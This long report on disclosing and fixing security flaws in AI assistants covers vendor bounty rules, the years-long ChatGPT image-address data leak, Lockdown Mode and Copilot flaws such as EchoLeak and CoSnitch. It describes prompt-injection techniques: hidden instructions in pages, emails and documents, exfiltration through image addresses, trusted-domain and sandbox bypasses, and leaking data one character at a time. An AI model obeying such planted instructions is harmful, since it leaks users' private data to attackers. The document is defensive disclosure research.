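In mid-2026 Anthropic opened the other programme, for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. The US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over such a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the programme pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may tell other affected vendors, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open rules to outside pressure, but they infer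 this from the timing, and Anthropic may have had other reasons.

Jailbreaks are also hard to rank by severity, because CVSS rates harm to data, which a jailbreak may not cause. Anthropic argues that developers and governments need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and has published a draft scale for discussion. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026). The scale rates four things: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how broad that gain is, how easily an attacker could turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it.

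If a vendor doesn't act on a report, the finder can try 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for flaws in other companies' AI products. It covers Perplexity's Comet browser, Cursor, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Atlas browser, among others. It also accepts jailbreaks of several vendors' models.

### The same hidden instruction, judged by its effect

Suppose a finder hides an instruction in a document, shares it with a second account, then logs in to that account and asks its assistant to summarise the document. The finder should own both accounts, since Anthropic, for example, forbids tests that would compromise anyone else's. How the vendor judges the report depends largely on what happens when the assistant reads the document.

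If the instruction only adds a false sentence to the summary, its effect stays in the user's own chat. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a harmful action or a leak, so a harmless false sentence would not qualify. Google's (2023) criteria for prompt attacks usually lead to a similar result. They cover injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets, and injections into tools whose answers decide something that directly affects victims. A false sentence about a lunch invitation would meet neither criterion. One that changed a score in a recruiter's CV tool might meet the second, although the model makes the same mistake in both cases. If the finder had instead typed the instruction into the chat to get forbidden content, both companies would treat it as a jailbreak.

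If the instruction makes the assistant delete appointments from the second account's calendar, the finder has a stronger case. An outsider has changed another person's account, which Google's criteria explicitly cover. OpenAI would accept it as a harmful action if it worked in at least half the runs. 0DIN has a category for unauthorised changes to data, including content in other accounts.

In the third case, the assistant finds a private message and puts its text into the address of an image on the finder's server. OpenAI's rules explicitly cover leaks of a user's sensitive information. 0DIN puts requests to an attacker's server in the same category as running unauthorised commands, which ranks above changes to data on its reward scale. For Anthropic's bounty, the finder would do best to identify the application feature that sent the data out, because the fact that the model followed the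 instruction could look like an excluded "model" issue. The finder can use the server's log to show what left the account, and a count of successful runs to answer the objection about reproducibility.

The hidden text could be almost identical in all three reports. Judging reports by the attack's result makes sense for a company deciding what to repair first, but a finder may notice the weakness before finding a harmful use for it. A report about the false sentence could have warned the vendor that strangers' text controls the assistant. Instead, these rules give the finder a reason to keep developing the attack before reporting it.

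### When several vendors share a flaw

Each of these channels reaches only one vendor, although the same attack often works on several companies' models, as Gray Swan's competition showed. This problem predates ChatGPT. Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and Anderson told the makers of various commercial language systems about a trick using invisible characters, and most of the companies did not introduce fixes at the time.

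A finder may not know who else a flaw affects. "They're not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators," says Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. An application may also use another company's model without making this obvious. Piao and colleagues want application vendors either to forward flaw reports to the model's developer or to name the developer so the finder can forward them.

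Even a finder who knows which companies a flaw affects has to fill in a different form for each. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The first vendor could pass the report on, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Some sharing may happen privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share information under an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much the members use it.

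Confidentiality rules can also stop a finder from telling other affected companies about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether finders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private jailbreak programmes may report the same jailbreak to another company it affects. The rules protect against someone publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can block it, but they could make an exception for reports to other affected companies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

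Anthropic's public bounty is more permissive but not entirely clear. Finders may report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, but Anthropic asks them not to tell any third party about the vulnerability in its own product until it gives written permission. A finder can apparently warn another vendor about that vendor's product, but should not mention that Claude has the same problem without that permission.

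In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities should extend to other AI flaws. Participants at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried the idea that year. The organisers gave them a document describing the model's purpose and the limits of the test. Reports needed statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes, whereas in an ordinary bug bounty the vendor alone decides whether a report is valid.

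*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for finders to use standard flaw reports, for developers to set up disclosure programmes that can handle flaws common to many models, and for outside testers to have legal protection. Stanford CRFM's summary of the work, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), adds a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone it concerns. CERT/CC has long filled this role for ordinary software.

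### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build part of that system. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including the forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those of public bodies and coordinators such as CISA and CERT/CC, and several AI incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them AI developers, bounty platforms and universities. Security researchers tried early versions by using them to report real flaws they had already found.

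The comparison revealed five problems:

1. Finders struggle to locate the right channel and learn how it works. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
2. Scope is unclear, and the systems classify flaws in incompatible ways. Some take only vulnerabilities, while others take only incidents that have already caused harm.
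3. The forms ask for very different amounts of information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields, and the form for ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53.
4. Recipients do not coordinate enough. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for working with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found no common format that would let computers exchange the reports. Only Google and CERT/CC ask whether the flaw is already public, which recipients need to know to judge its urgency.
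5. Few systems explain what to do when the evidence itself may be illegal. A finder who shows that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material could commit an offence by keeping or sending the images.

In the consultations, finders wanted a short form, while the people receiving reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows only those that fit the case.

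The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise the finder identifies the affected products and describes the flaw, its effects and how to reproduce it. The software then suggests recipients, including the developers of those products, coordinators and incident databases.

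The finder chooses among these recipients and can send the same report to all of them at once. FLARE-AI produces the report in a structured format that other systems can read and convert, for instance into the form CERT/CC uses. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

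FLARE-AI can spare finders much of the repeated work, but it cannot make vendors accept jailbreaks that their policies exclude. It also relies on the finder to say which products are affected, unless a coordinator investigates. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker handling.

FLARE-AI went online on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration. Zhu and colleagues said at the launch that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. One destination was VINCE, the platform CERT/CC used to coordinate disclosure, according to Carnegie Mellon University. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part.

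On 17 September, CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). It is unclear whether FLARE-AI's connection carried over to the new platform.

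## Why did one ChatGPT data leak keep coming back from 2023 to 2025?

A researcher can report a flaw through the right channel, with good evidence, and still wait years for a lasting fix. In April 2023 Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak a user's conversation by loading an image. OpenAI at first declined to fix it. That December it began checking image addresses before loading them, but only in the web version, and over the next two years researchers kept finding addresses that the check wrongly accepted. Meanwhile, OpenAI added features that gave attackers more to steal.

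### How an image address carries data

ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes the image's web address in brackets. The chat window turns this into a web image, which the user's browser requests from the computer at that address. The browser does this without a click from the user, as Rehberger explained in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*.

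Suppose a user has told ChatGPT about a medical appointment and then asks it to summarise a malicious web page. An instruction hidden in the page can make the model add the appointment details to the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the image is requested, the server logs those details.

Other people besides Rehberger knew about the leak. On 14 April 2023, Willison (2023) described a version by Roman Samoilenko in which the image was a single pixel, too small to notice. Samoilenko's web page added a malicious instruction to any text that a visitor copied, so the visitor could paste the instruction into ChatGPT without realising.

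### "Won't fix"

Rehberger reported the leak on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI marked it "won't fix", he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps*. He thought it deserved a "high" severity score under CVSS. OpenAI had no bug bounty in early 2023, so he emailed the company and found little interest in fixing the leak, he recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI received the report and made a decision on it, so the lack of a bounty programme doesn't explain the outcome, though a programme might have given him a clearer procedure. OpenAI doesn't discuss that decision in its 2026 articles about its defences, so its reasons are unclear.

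Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. Rehberger reported it, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. These rules can limit where the browser loads images from, even if the model writes a different address. Anyone can read the rules, so whoever found the flaw can see exactly what the vendor changed. Anthropic also closed the leak in Claude while OpenAI still classed it as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

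A strict rule like Microsoft's, which blocks most outside images, would have become harder for OpenAI to adopt as time passed. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Rehberger argued that a fix in April 2023 would have been simple and taken little effort. Since then, more and more plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, had come to rely on loading outside images. OpenAI could no longer block those images without breaking the plugins.

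New features also made the leak more useful to attackers. Custom Instructions let a user write instructions that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. An attacker who planted an instruction there could receive a summary of each later exchange, long after the user had closed the malicious page. Plugins gave the model access to more data. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft article about these techniques on 23 September 2023 and got only an automated response, according to his Embrace The Red post *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

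### A check in the web version only

In December 2023 Rehberger published a demonstration that used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that one user sets up and others can use. His GPT sent its users' conversations to his server. It still worked days later, when he showed it live with a consenting victim. The next morning he found that OpenAI had started to check image addresses. Given the timing, his demonstration may have hurried OpenAI, but the leak had been public for eight months, and OpenAI may already have been preparing the check.

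Rehberger examined the check, called "url_safe", in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to OpenAI's server. If the server replied that the address was unsafe, the page did not load the image. This design also let OpenAI look through the addresses it received for signs of an attack.

The fix was weak because each version of ChatGPT had to run the check itself by asking the server. The iPhone app did not, so the original attack still worked there, and Rehberger expected it to work on the Android app too. He suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would protect every app. He guessed that OpenAI had put it in the web page for speed, so that users could see an answer while the model was still writing it.

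Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked". He would have expected OpenAI to block all images from outside domains, and he thought a creative attacker could still hide data in a file name or the first part of a domain name.

OpenAI did not publish its rules for which addresses counted as safe, so outsiders had to work them out by trial and error. Rehberger set up 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT loaded nine of them. He could not see why it accepted the address for "a" and rejected the one for "d". Nine were enough to show that data could still get out. If ChatGPT requests the image for "h" and then the one for "i", whoever runs the server can read "hi" from its log, although neither address contains any of the user's text. This method is slow, and a user might notice the extra images. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images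 in each answer.

### Trusted domains that strangers could use

The security firm Imperva reported in *From ChatBot To SpyBot* that the check accepted any bare domain name but usually rejected subdomains, the optional parts in front of the name. The restriction made sense because an attacker can create a new subdomain for each piece of stolen data for free, whereas a new domain costs money. But the check made exceptions for some well-known companies. It accepted every subdomain of google.com, and on openai.com it also accepted any text after the domain name. Imperva noted that a redirect on such a site, a page that forwards visitors to another address, might let an attacker get around the restriction entirely.

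Tenable, another security firm, found that the check always accepted addresses at bing.com. Its researchers bypassed the check and could reach any website.

Rehberger reported several bypasses to OpenAI in October 2024 and presented some at the Black Hat Europe conference that year. In 2025, he was surprised to find that some still worked. The easiest used windows.net, a Microsoft domain that hosts cloud storage. Anyone can open a storage account there and see the data sent to it in the account's request log. The check also accepted apache.org, where Rehberger found a way to see the logs for one site.

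By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier chats because its system prompt included information about them. A malicious PDF could therefore make ChatGPT send out the contents of old conversations as well as the current one. In 2023 the same leak would mostly have exposed one conversation and whatever the user wrote after it.

In the month before publication, Rehberger asked OpenAI several times whether it had fixed the bypasses, but received no update. He published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red in August 2025, leaving out the exact wording of his injection because the attack might still work. He advised OpenAI to approve fewer domains, publish the list, and let business customers set their own. A public list would also help attackers choose a target, but Imperva, Tenable and Rehberger had all found gaps in the list while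 it was secret.

OpenAI was changing the check. Before publishing, Rehberger had noticed that it no longer ran visibly in the browser. He later wrote that further changes around August 2025 had stopped the attacks he showed at Black Hat and in his August series on AI products.

ChatGPT's apps were slower to get protection. The check was also missing for a time from the macOS app, according to Embrace The Red. Other products had the image leak too. In *Trust No AI* (2024), Rehberger listed 11 products where he had found it, eight of them from Google or Microsoft, and noted that mobile and desktop apps were often affected.

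### Addresses that already exist

Agents that browse the web widened the problem, because they can send data to an address without showing an image. Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources, including a user's email if the user allows it, and writes a report. Radware, a security firm, hid instructions in an email to make Deep Research send out personal data. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the model refused the first, direct attempts as malicious, but a later attempt worked.

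OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from adding text to a web address it was given. Radware then supplied a separate address for every letter and digit, much as Rehberger had done in 2023, and the data leaked one character at a time. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI then restricted the links that ChatGPT could open from emails, allowing those in a well-known public index.

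On 28 January 2026 OpenAI published a paper explaining the reasoning behind its newer defence, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Two of its engineers, Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, summarised the design in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). They had rejected a list of trusted sites for two reasons. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A list strict enough to be safe would also produce constant warnings, and people would learn to click through them without reading.

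The new rule approves single addresses instead of whole sites. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores public web pages and records their addresses as a search engine does. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded exactly that address. A newspaper article's address passes because it existed before the conversation began. If an injection adds the user's medical appointment to the end of it, the crawler has almost certainly not recorded the resulting address.

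The rule works only if the crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it could learn addresses from chats, an address containing private data might enter the index and pass the check next time. The rule also deals with the windows.net bypass, because the domain's owner no longer matters. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed in, for the rest of that chat.

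When an address fails the check, ChatGPT either tries another website or shows the user the full address with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation. The user can still open the address. OpenAI has since extended this protection, now called Safe Url, to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches in Deep Research, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code, similarly asks for consent before a program contacts outside systems.

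### What can still leak

An attacker can still extract information by controlling which approved pages the model visits. Suppose the attacker has a blog with ten pages in OpenAI's index and assigns one digit to each page. A hidden instruction could make the model reveal a six-digit code by visiting the page for each digit in order. With 1,000 indexed pages, each could stand for three digits, and two visits would be enough. A visit to one of *N* approved pages can carry log₂ *N* bits, which is about 5 bits for 36 pages and 10 bits for 1,000.

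Rehberger had described this trick in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in the paper. Most blogs of any size already have the 36 indexed pages it requires. The method is limited because requests can arrive out of order and a browser may reuse a saved copy of a page instead of requesting it again. Rehberger proposed exploiting the second limit by preventing an agent from requesting the same address twice in a session. This would hinder an attacker who needs the same letter repeatedly, but it would do much less to stop one with thousands of pages, who can give a common letter several addresses.

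Anthropic similarly lets Claude open only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a way to leak data despite this rule, again letter by letter.

A good rule also protects only the features that use it. Rehberger still worried that some OpenAI developers might not know about the address check and would build new features without it. PromptArmor described such a case in the tool OpenAI gives other companies to review their chatbots' conversations. A company's chatbot could block a malicious answer before the customer saw it. But when a developer later opened the blocked answer in OpenAI's tool to investigate, the tool could load the image and send the customer's data to the attacker.

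On 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI described its rule, Yang, Na and Choi got ChatGPT to fetch a newly built web address containing a made-up birthday (*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, 2026). This was a single demonstration, and it does not show whether that part of ChatGPT lacked the check or the check failed.

OpenAI uses safety training as well as the address check. Spânu and Shadwell write that most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because this training makes the model refuse, and Radware's early failures support this. But they also cite an email attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. They compare the model to a customer service worker who is bound to meet some persuasive liars. Just as an employer would limit the refunds such a worker can grant, OpenAI tries to limit what a deceived model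 can do. Microsoft's fix of May 2023 followed similar reasoning and did not depend on the model resisting the injection. Rehberger called the 2026 design "a significant improvement", though not a complete solution.

### Lockdown Mode

The address check covers only data that leaves in a web address the model tries to load. The security company Check Point found a different route out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), that environment was supposed to have no connection to the public internet but had a hidden one, and a single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send messages and uploaded files through it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

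A week before that fix, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off many of ChatGPT's outside connections at once. OpenAI first offered it to organisations such as large companies, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends the setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and describes it as unnecessary for most users.

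Lockdown Mode restricts what ChatGPT can do, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. For example, ChatGPT can read only web pages that OpenAI has already saved, so an injected instruction to visit an attacker's site sends no data out. As a result, search results may be old or missing. The table is based on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page as of early December 2026.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
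|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas | No network access, even with the user's approval |
| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis; it can use files that the user uploads |
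| Connected apps | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators decide in managed workspaces |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent prompt injection. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. Willison (2026), who had criticized the 2023 check, wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me", since it removes the route an attacker needs to send stolen data out.

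In the same month that it introduced Lockdown Mode, OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that lets users preview web pages in the chat when the model writes the code for them. Code from a stranger could be malicious, so ChatGPT displays the page in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to keep the code away from the user's data and the internet. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found a way out of the sandbox that also bypassed Lockdown Mode.

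The sandbox's settings let a page open popup windows that were exempt from the sandbox's restrictions. OpenAI had tried to control popups by replacing the browser's usual command for opening them with one that asked the user first. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes Check Point explaining that a page could create another page inside itself, where the original command still worked. A popup opened from there could contact any server.

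The consequences were worst in the older desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, where a popup could open without a click. A malicious custom GPT could send the whole chat to an attacker while the user talked to it (Duggan, 2026, *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*). In a browser, an attacker could use a popup with a fake ChatGPT update to trick the user into installing malware.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed both popup permissions from the sandbox. The browser now blocks the popup even if a page can find the original command. Check Point retested the attack, confirmed that it no longer worked, and published its findings on 5 November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that OpenAI made the change on its own servers. Duggan found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real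 attack, but could not establish how long it had existed.

Parameter Labs published details of another serious flaw in the preview a week before Check Point's report. An attacker could send someone a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation containing a malicious page. If the recipient opened the preview, the page's code could act as that person on ChatGPT's website and take over the account. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different but affected the same component.

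## How long do fixes take, and is that slower than for other software?

Microsoft and OpenAI have taken from eight days to more than seven months to fix serious flaws in their AI assistants. The ChatGPT image leak took more than two years, which is unusually long for a flaw that was eventually fixed. Vendors of ordinary software typically take three to four months after a private report, and Google's Chrome team takes five to six weeks. The AI fixes therefore look somewhat slow, but only a few cases have usable dates, and the people who found the flaws chose which ones to publish.

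### Eight fixes with dates

Most of these cases concern Microsoft's Copilot products. Aim Security found a leak called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot read when the user later asked it something else. Copilot then leaked private data through an image address, without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how the attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and link removal, then sent the data out through a Microsoft domain that the page's rules allowed.

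Varonis, another security firm, found the Reprompt and CoSnitch attacks in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Both attacks began with a genuine Microsoft link whose address contained a prompt. When the victim clicked, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Copilot's safeguard against sending private data to outside addresses covered only the first request, according to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), so the prompt could tell Copilot to do everything twice. CoSnitch relied on an undocumented setting that made prompts run automatically. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers learned of the setting from Copilot, which named it while explaining why such an attack could not work.

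Tenable reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT in April 2025 and later described it in *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025).

The table shows the number of days from the first report until the vendor said the flaw was closed. Where a source gives only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible times. Rehberger, Tenable and Varonis published most of the dates themselves, including one case from 2024 in *Trust No AI*. The dates for Reprompt come from Red Hot Cyber, those for EchoLeak mainly from The Decoder, and those for the shared-link takeover from The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026).

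| Product and flaw | Finder | Reported | Fixed | Days | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, account takeover through a shared chat | Parameter Labs | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 8 | P1, OpenAI's highest |
| Consumer Copilot, false memories | Rehberger | October 2025 | 6 December 2025 | 36–66 | Not given |
| ChatGPT, prompts that run from a link | Tenable | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 87 | High (Tenable) |
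| Copilot Personal, Reprompt | Varonis | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 | Not given |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, "Copirate 365" preview leak | Rehberger | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 | Not given |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Aim Security | January 2025 | By 12 June 2025 | About 150 | CVSS 9.3 or 7.5 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, data hidden in a link | Rehberger | February 2024 | July 2024 | 123–181 | Not given |
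| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch | Varonis | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 | CVSS 8.8 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak | Varonis | Not given | By 15 June 2026 | Unknown | CVSS 6.5 or 7.5 |

Eight of the nine fixes can be timed, and they took a median of 130 to 140 days. The five that took more than four months were all at Microsoft. OpenAI's two took 8 and 87 days, but OpenAI also left the image leak open for so long, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the two companies. The table includes nothing from Google or Anthropic.

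More severe flaws did not get faster fixes. CoSnitch, which took the longest to fix, has a CVSS score of 8.8, just below the critical range, according to the United Nations University. The scores also depend on who assigns them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft called SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

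### Where the time goes

The Microsoft 365 Copilot preview had a flaw that could leak data by loading external fonts. Rehberger's report on it has the fullest timeline of the Microsoft cases. His blog, Embrace The Red, gives these dates.

| Day | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 October 2025 | Rehberger reports the leak |
| 2 | 18 October | Microsoft opens a case |
| 27 | 12 November | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce the leak |
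| 34 | 19 November | Rehberger sends a fuller demonstration, in which the attack persists in Copilot's memory |
| 62 | 17 December | Microsoft awards a bounty |
| 132 | 25 February 2026 | Microsoft is rolling out the fix |
| 140 | 5 March | Microsoft marks the flaw as fixed |

Microsoft opened the case quickly, and the final rollout may have taken little more than a week. Reproducing the leak took 25 days. The varying output of language models probably added little to that time, because testing this channel did not require an injection.

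The 105 days between confirmation and the rollout made up three quarters of the total. Rehberger's log doesn't show what Microsoft was doing in that time, but his findings suggest one reason the work was slow. His attack worked in desktop Word and in the online versions of Word and Excel, and the lists of permitted addresses differed between products. Some lists included test systems, and some entries contained what looked like employees' user names, so many teams had probably added to the lists over the years. Microsoft had to correct all the lists or find a single change that made them irrelevant.

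Microsoft reported on 6 December that it had fixed the persistent version of the attack, in which a planted memory made Copilot leak passwords in later conversations. The preview could still load external fonts for another three months, so an attacker could steal data during a single conversation. The memory fix, which probably involved training and filtering, did not require Microsoft to rework the preview in every product.

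A first fix can also fail. OpenAI began to roll out a repair for Tenable's link flaw within a week, to 1% of users, and on 30 April 2025 it told Tenable that all users had it. Six days later Tenable found that the flaw was still there. OpenAI asked for more information and then for ideas on how to fix it, which Tenable sent. In early June OpenAI was still working on a fix. On 10 July Tenable reminded OpenAI that it would publish on 14 July, exactly 90 days after the report. OpenAI replied the next day that it had improved its address check and limited when a link could submit a prompt by itself. That reply came 87 days after the report, but the fix would count as taking 15 days if measured to OpenAI's first announcement.

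EchoLeak followed a similar course. Microsoft released a first fix in April 2025, but new problems appeared in May, The Decoder reported. Aim Security withheld its findings until Microsoft had dealt with those too.

OpenAI fixed the shared-link takeover, which had a specific cause in ordinary web code, in only eight days. The attacker's page ran in the preview's sandbox, where it could not read the main ChatGPT page but could send it messages. If the chat also contained an interactive graph, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page. MathLive accepted messages without checking where they came from, and a message could carry web code that ran with the user's access. OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised its priority from P2 to P1 and updated both current versions of the ChatGPT web page so that both rejected the messages.

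The repair was easy to verify, since the page either accepts such a message or rejects it. But flaws with a specific cause do not always get a quick fix. CoSnitch depended on an undocumented setting in a web address. Microsoft could presumably have switched that setting off early, but the full fix took at least 230 days. Varonis gives no dates between its report and the patch. The attack also used Copilot's ability to fetch web pages and save memories, which may have been harder to change because users want both features.

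### How long ordinary software takes

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research, used two public sources to measure fix times for ordinary software. One was the Zero Day Initiative, which applies a 120-day deadline to many vendors. It has published 14,738 advisories since 2016, with the dates of each report and release. The review sampled 1,417 of them, spread over every quarter. Among the flaws that vendors had fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

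The median fix time in the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series. The data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the high median could be chance or the first sign of a slowdown.

The other source was the public bug tracker of Chrome, Google's web browser. Chrome's median for reports from outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days. Chrome's figures show what one well-staffed team can do with its own product, while the Zero Day Initiative's are closer to what a finder can expect from vendors in general.

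Figures for ordinary software so far give little reason to think that vendors of AI products are slow because they receive too many reports. From January to October 2026, the CVE list grew by 89,749 records, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and a larger share of the new records were for severe flaws, but fix times barely changed. An AI company with a young security team may still struggle with a number of reports that Google can handle.

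These medians leave out the many flaws that nobody fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in 82 of 87 carefully selected reports from Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Maintainers had fixed the flaws in 165 (5%) of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly. The programmes also differ in their targets and in how old the reports are, so the way they report flaws is only one possible explanation for the difference in fix rates.

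### How far the comparison holds

The median time for the eight AI fixes is about two to six weeks longer than the Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians and roughly three months longer than Chrome's. With so few cases, a couple of quick fixes would eliminate the gap with the Zero Day Initiative.

The samples also differ in how they were chosen. Lbath and colleagues sampled from a complete list of advisories, although the Zero Day Initiative had already chosen which flaws to buy. The AI cases are flaws that a security firm or a well-known researcher thought worth writing about. Vendors may fix such striking flaws faster than less dramatic ones, which would make AI fixes look faster than they usually are. But slow fixes may also be overrepresented, because a finder who has waited eight months has an extra reason to publish, while a minor flaw that a vendor fixes in a week may never become public.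 It's hard to say which bias is stronger.

Neither source for ordinary software gives separate figures for AI assistants, and Piao and colleagues did not track fixes in their survey of AI companies.

AI vendors should be able to distribute fixes faster than other software vendors, because most of the flaws in the table were on the vendor's own computers, where a fix reaches every user without anyone installing it. OpenAI's first repair of the Tenable flaw went from 1% of users to all of them in eight days, and Microsoft finished its preview fix eight days after Rehberger noted that the rollout was under way. Distribution therefore accounts for very little of the delay in these cases. Vendors spent most of the time on work before the release, or on repeating that work after a first fix had failed.

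After a fix is released, users of ordinary software often wait much longer to get it. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that in large organisations a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. In another study, even automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Someone whose AI assistant gets a server-side fix on day 140 may be protected sooner than an office worker whose employer receives an ordinary patch on day 100 and installs it months later.

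AI browsers are an exception because people install them. Pedhapati and sudi, researchers at the security firm Hacktron, found that a flaw on OpenAI's forum website let an attacker control tabs in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and watch which pages the user opened. They report in *Pwning OpenAI Atlas* that OpenAI fixed the flaw in a new version of the browser. Users were protected only once they had that version.

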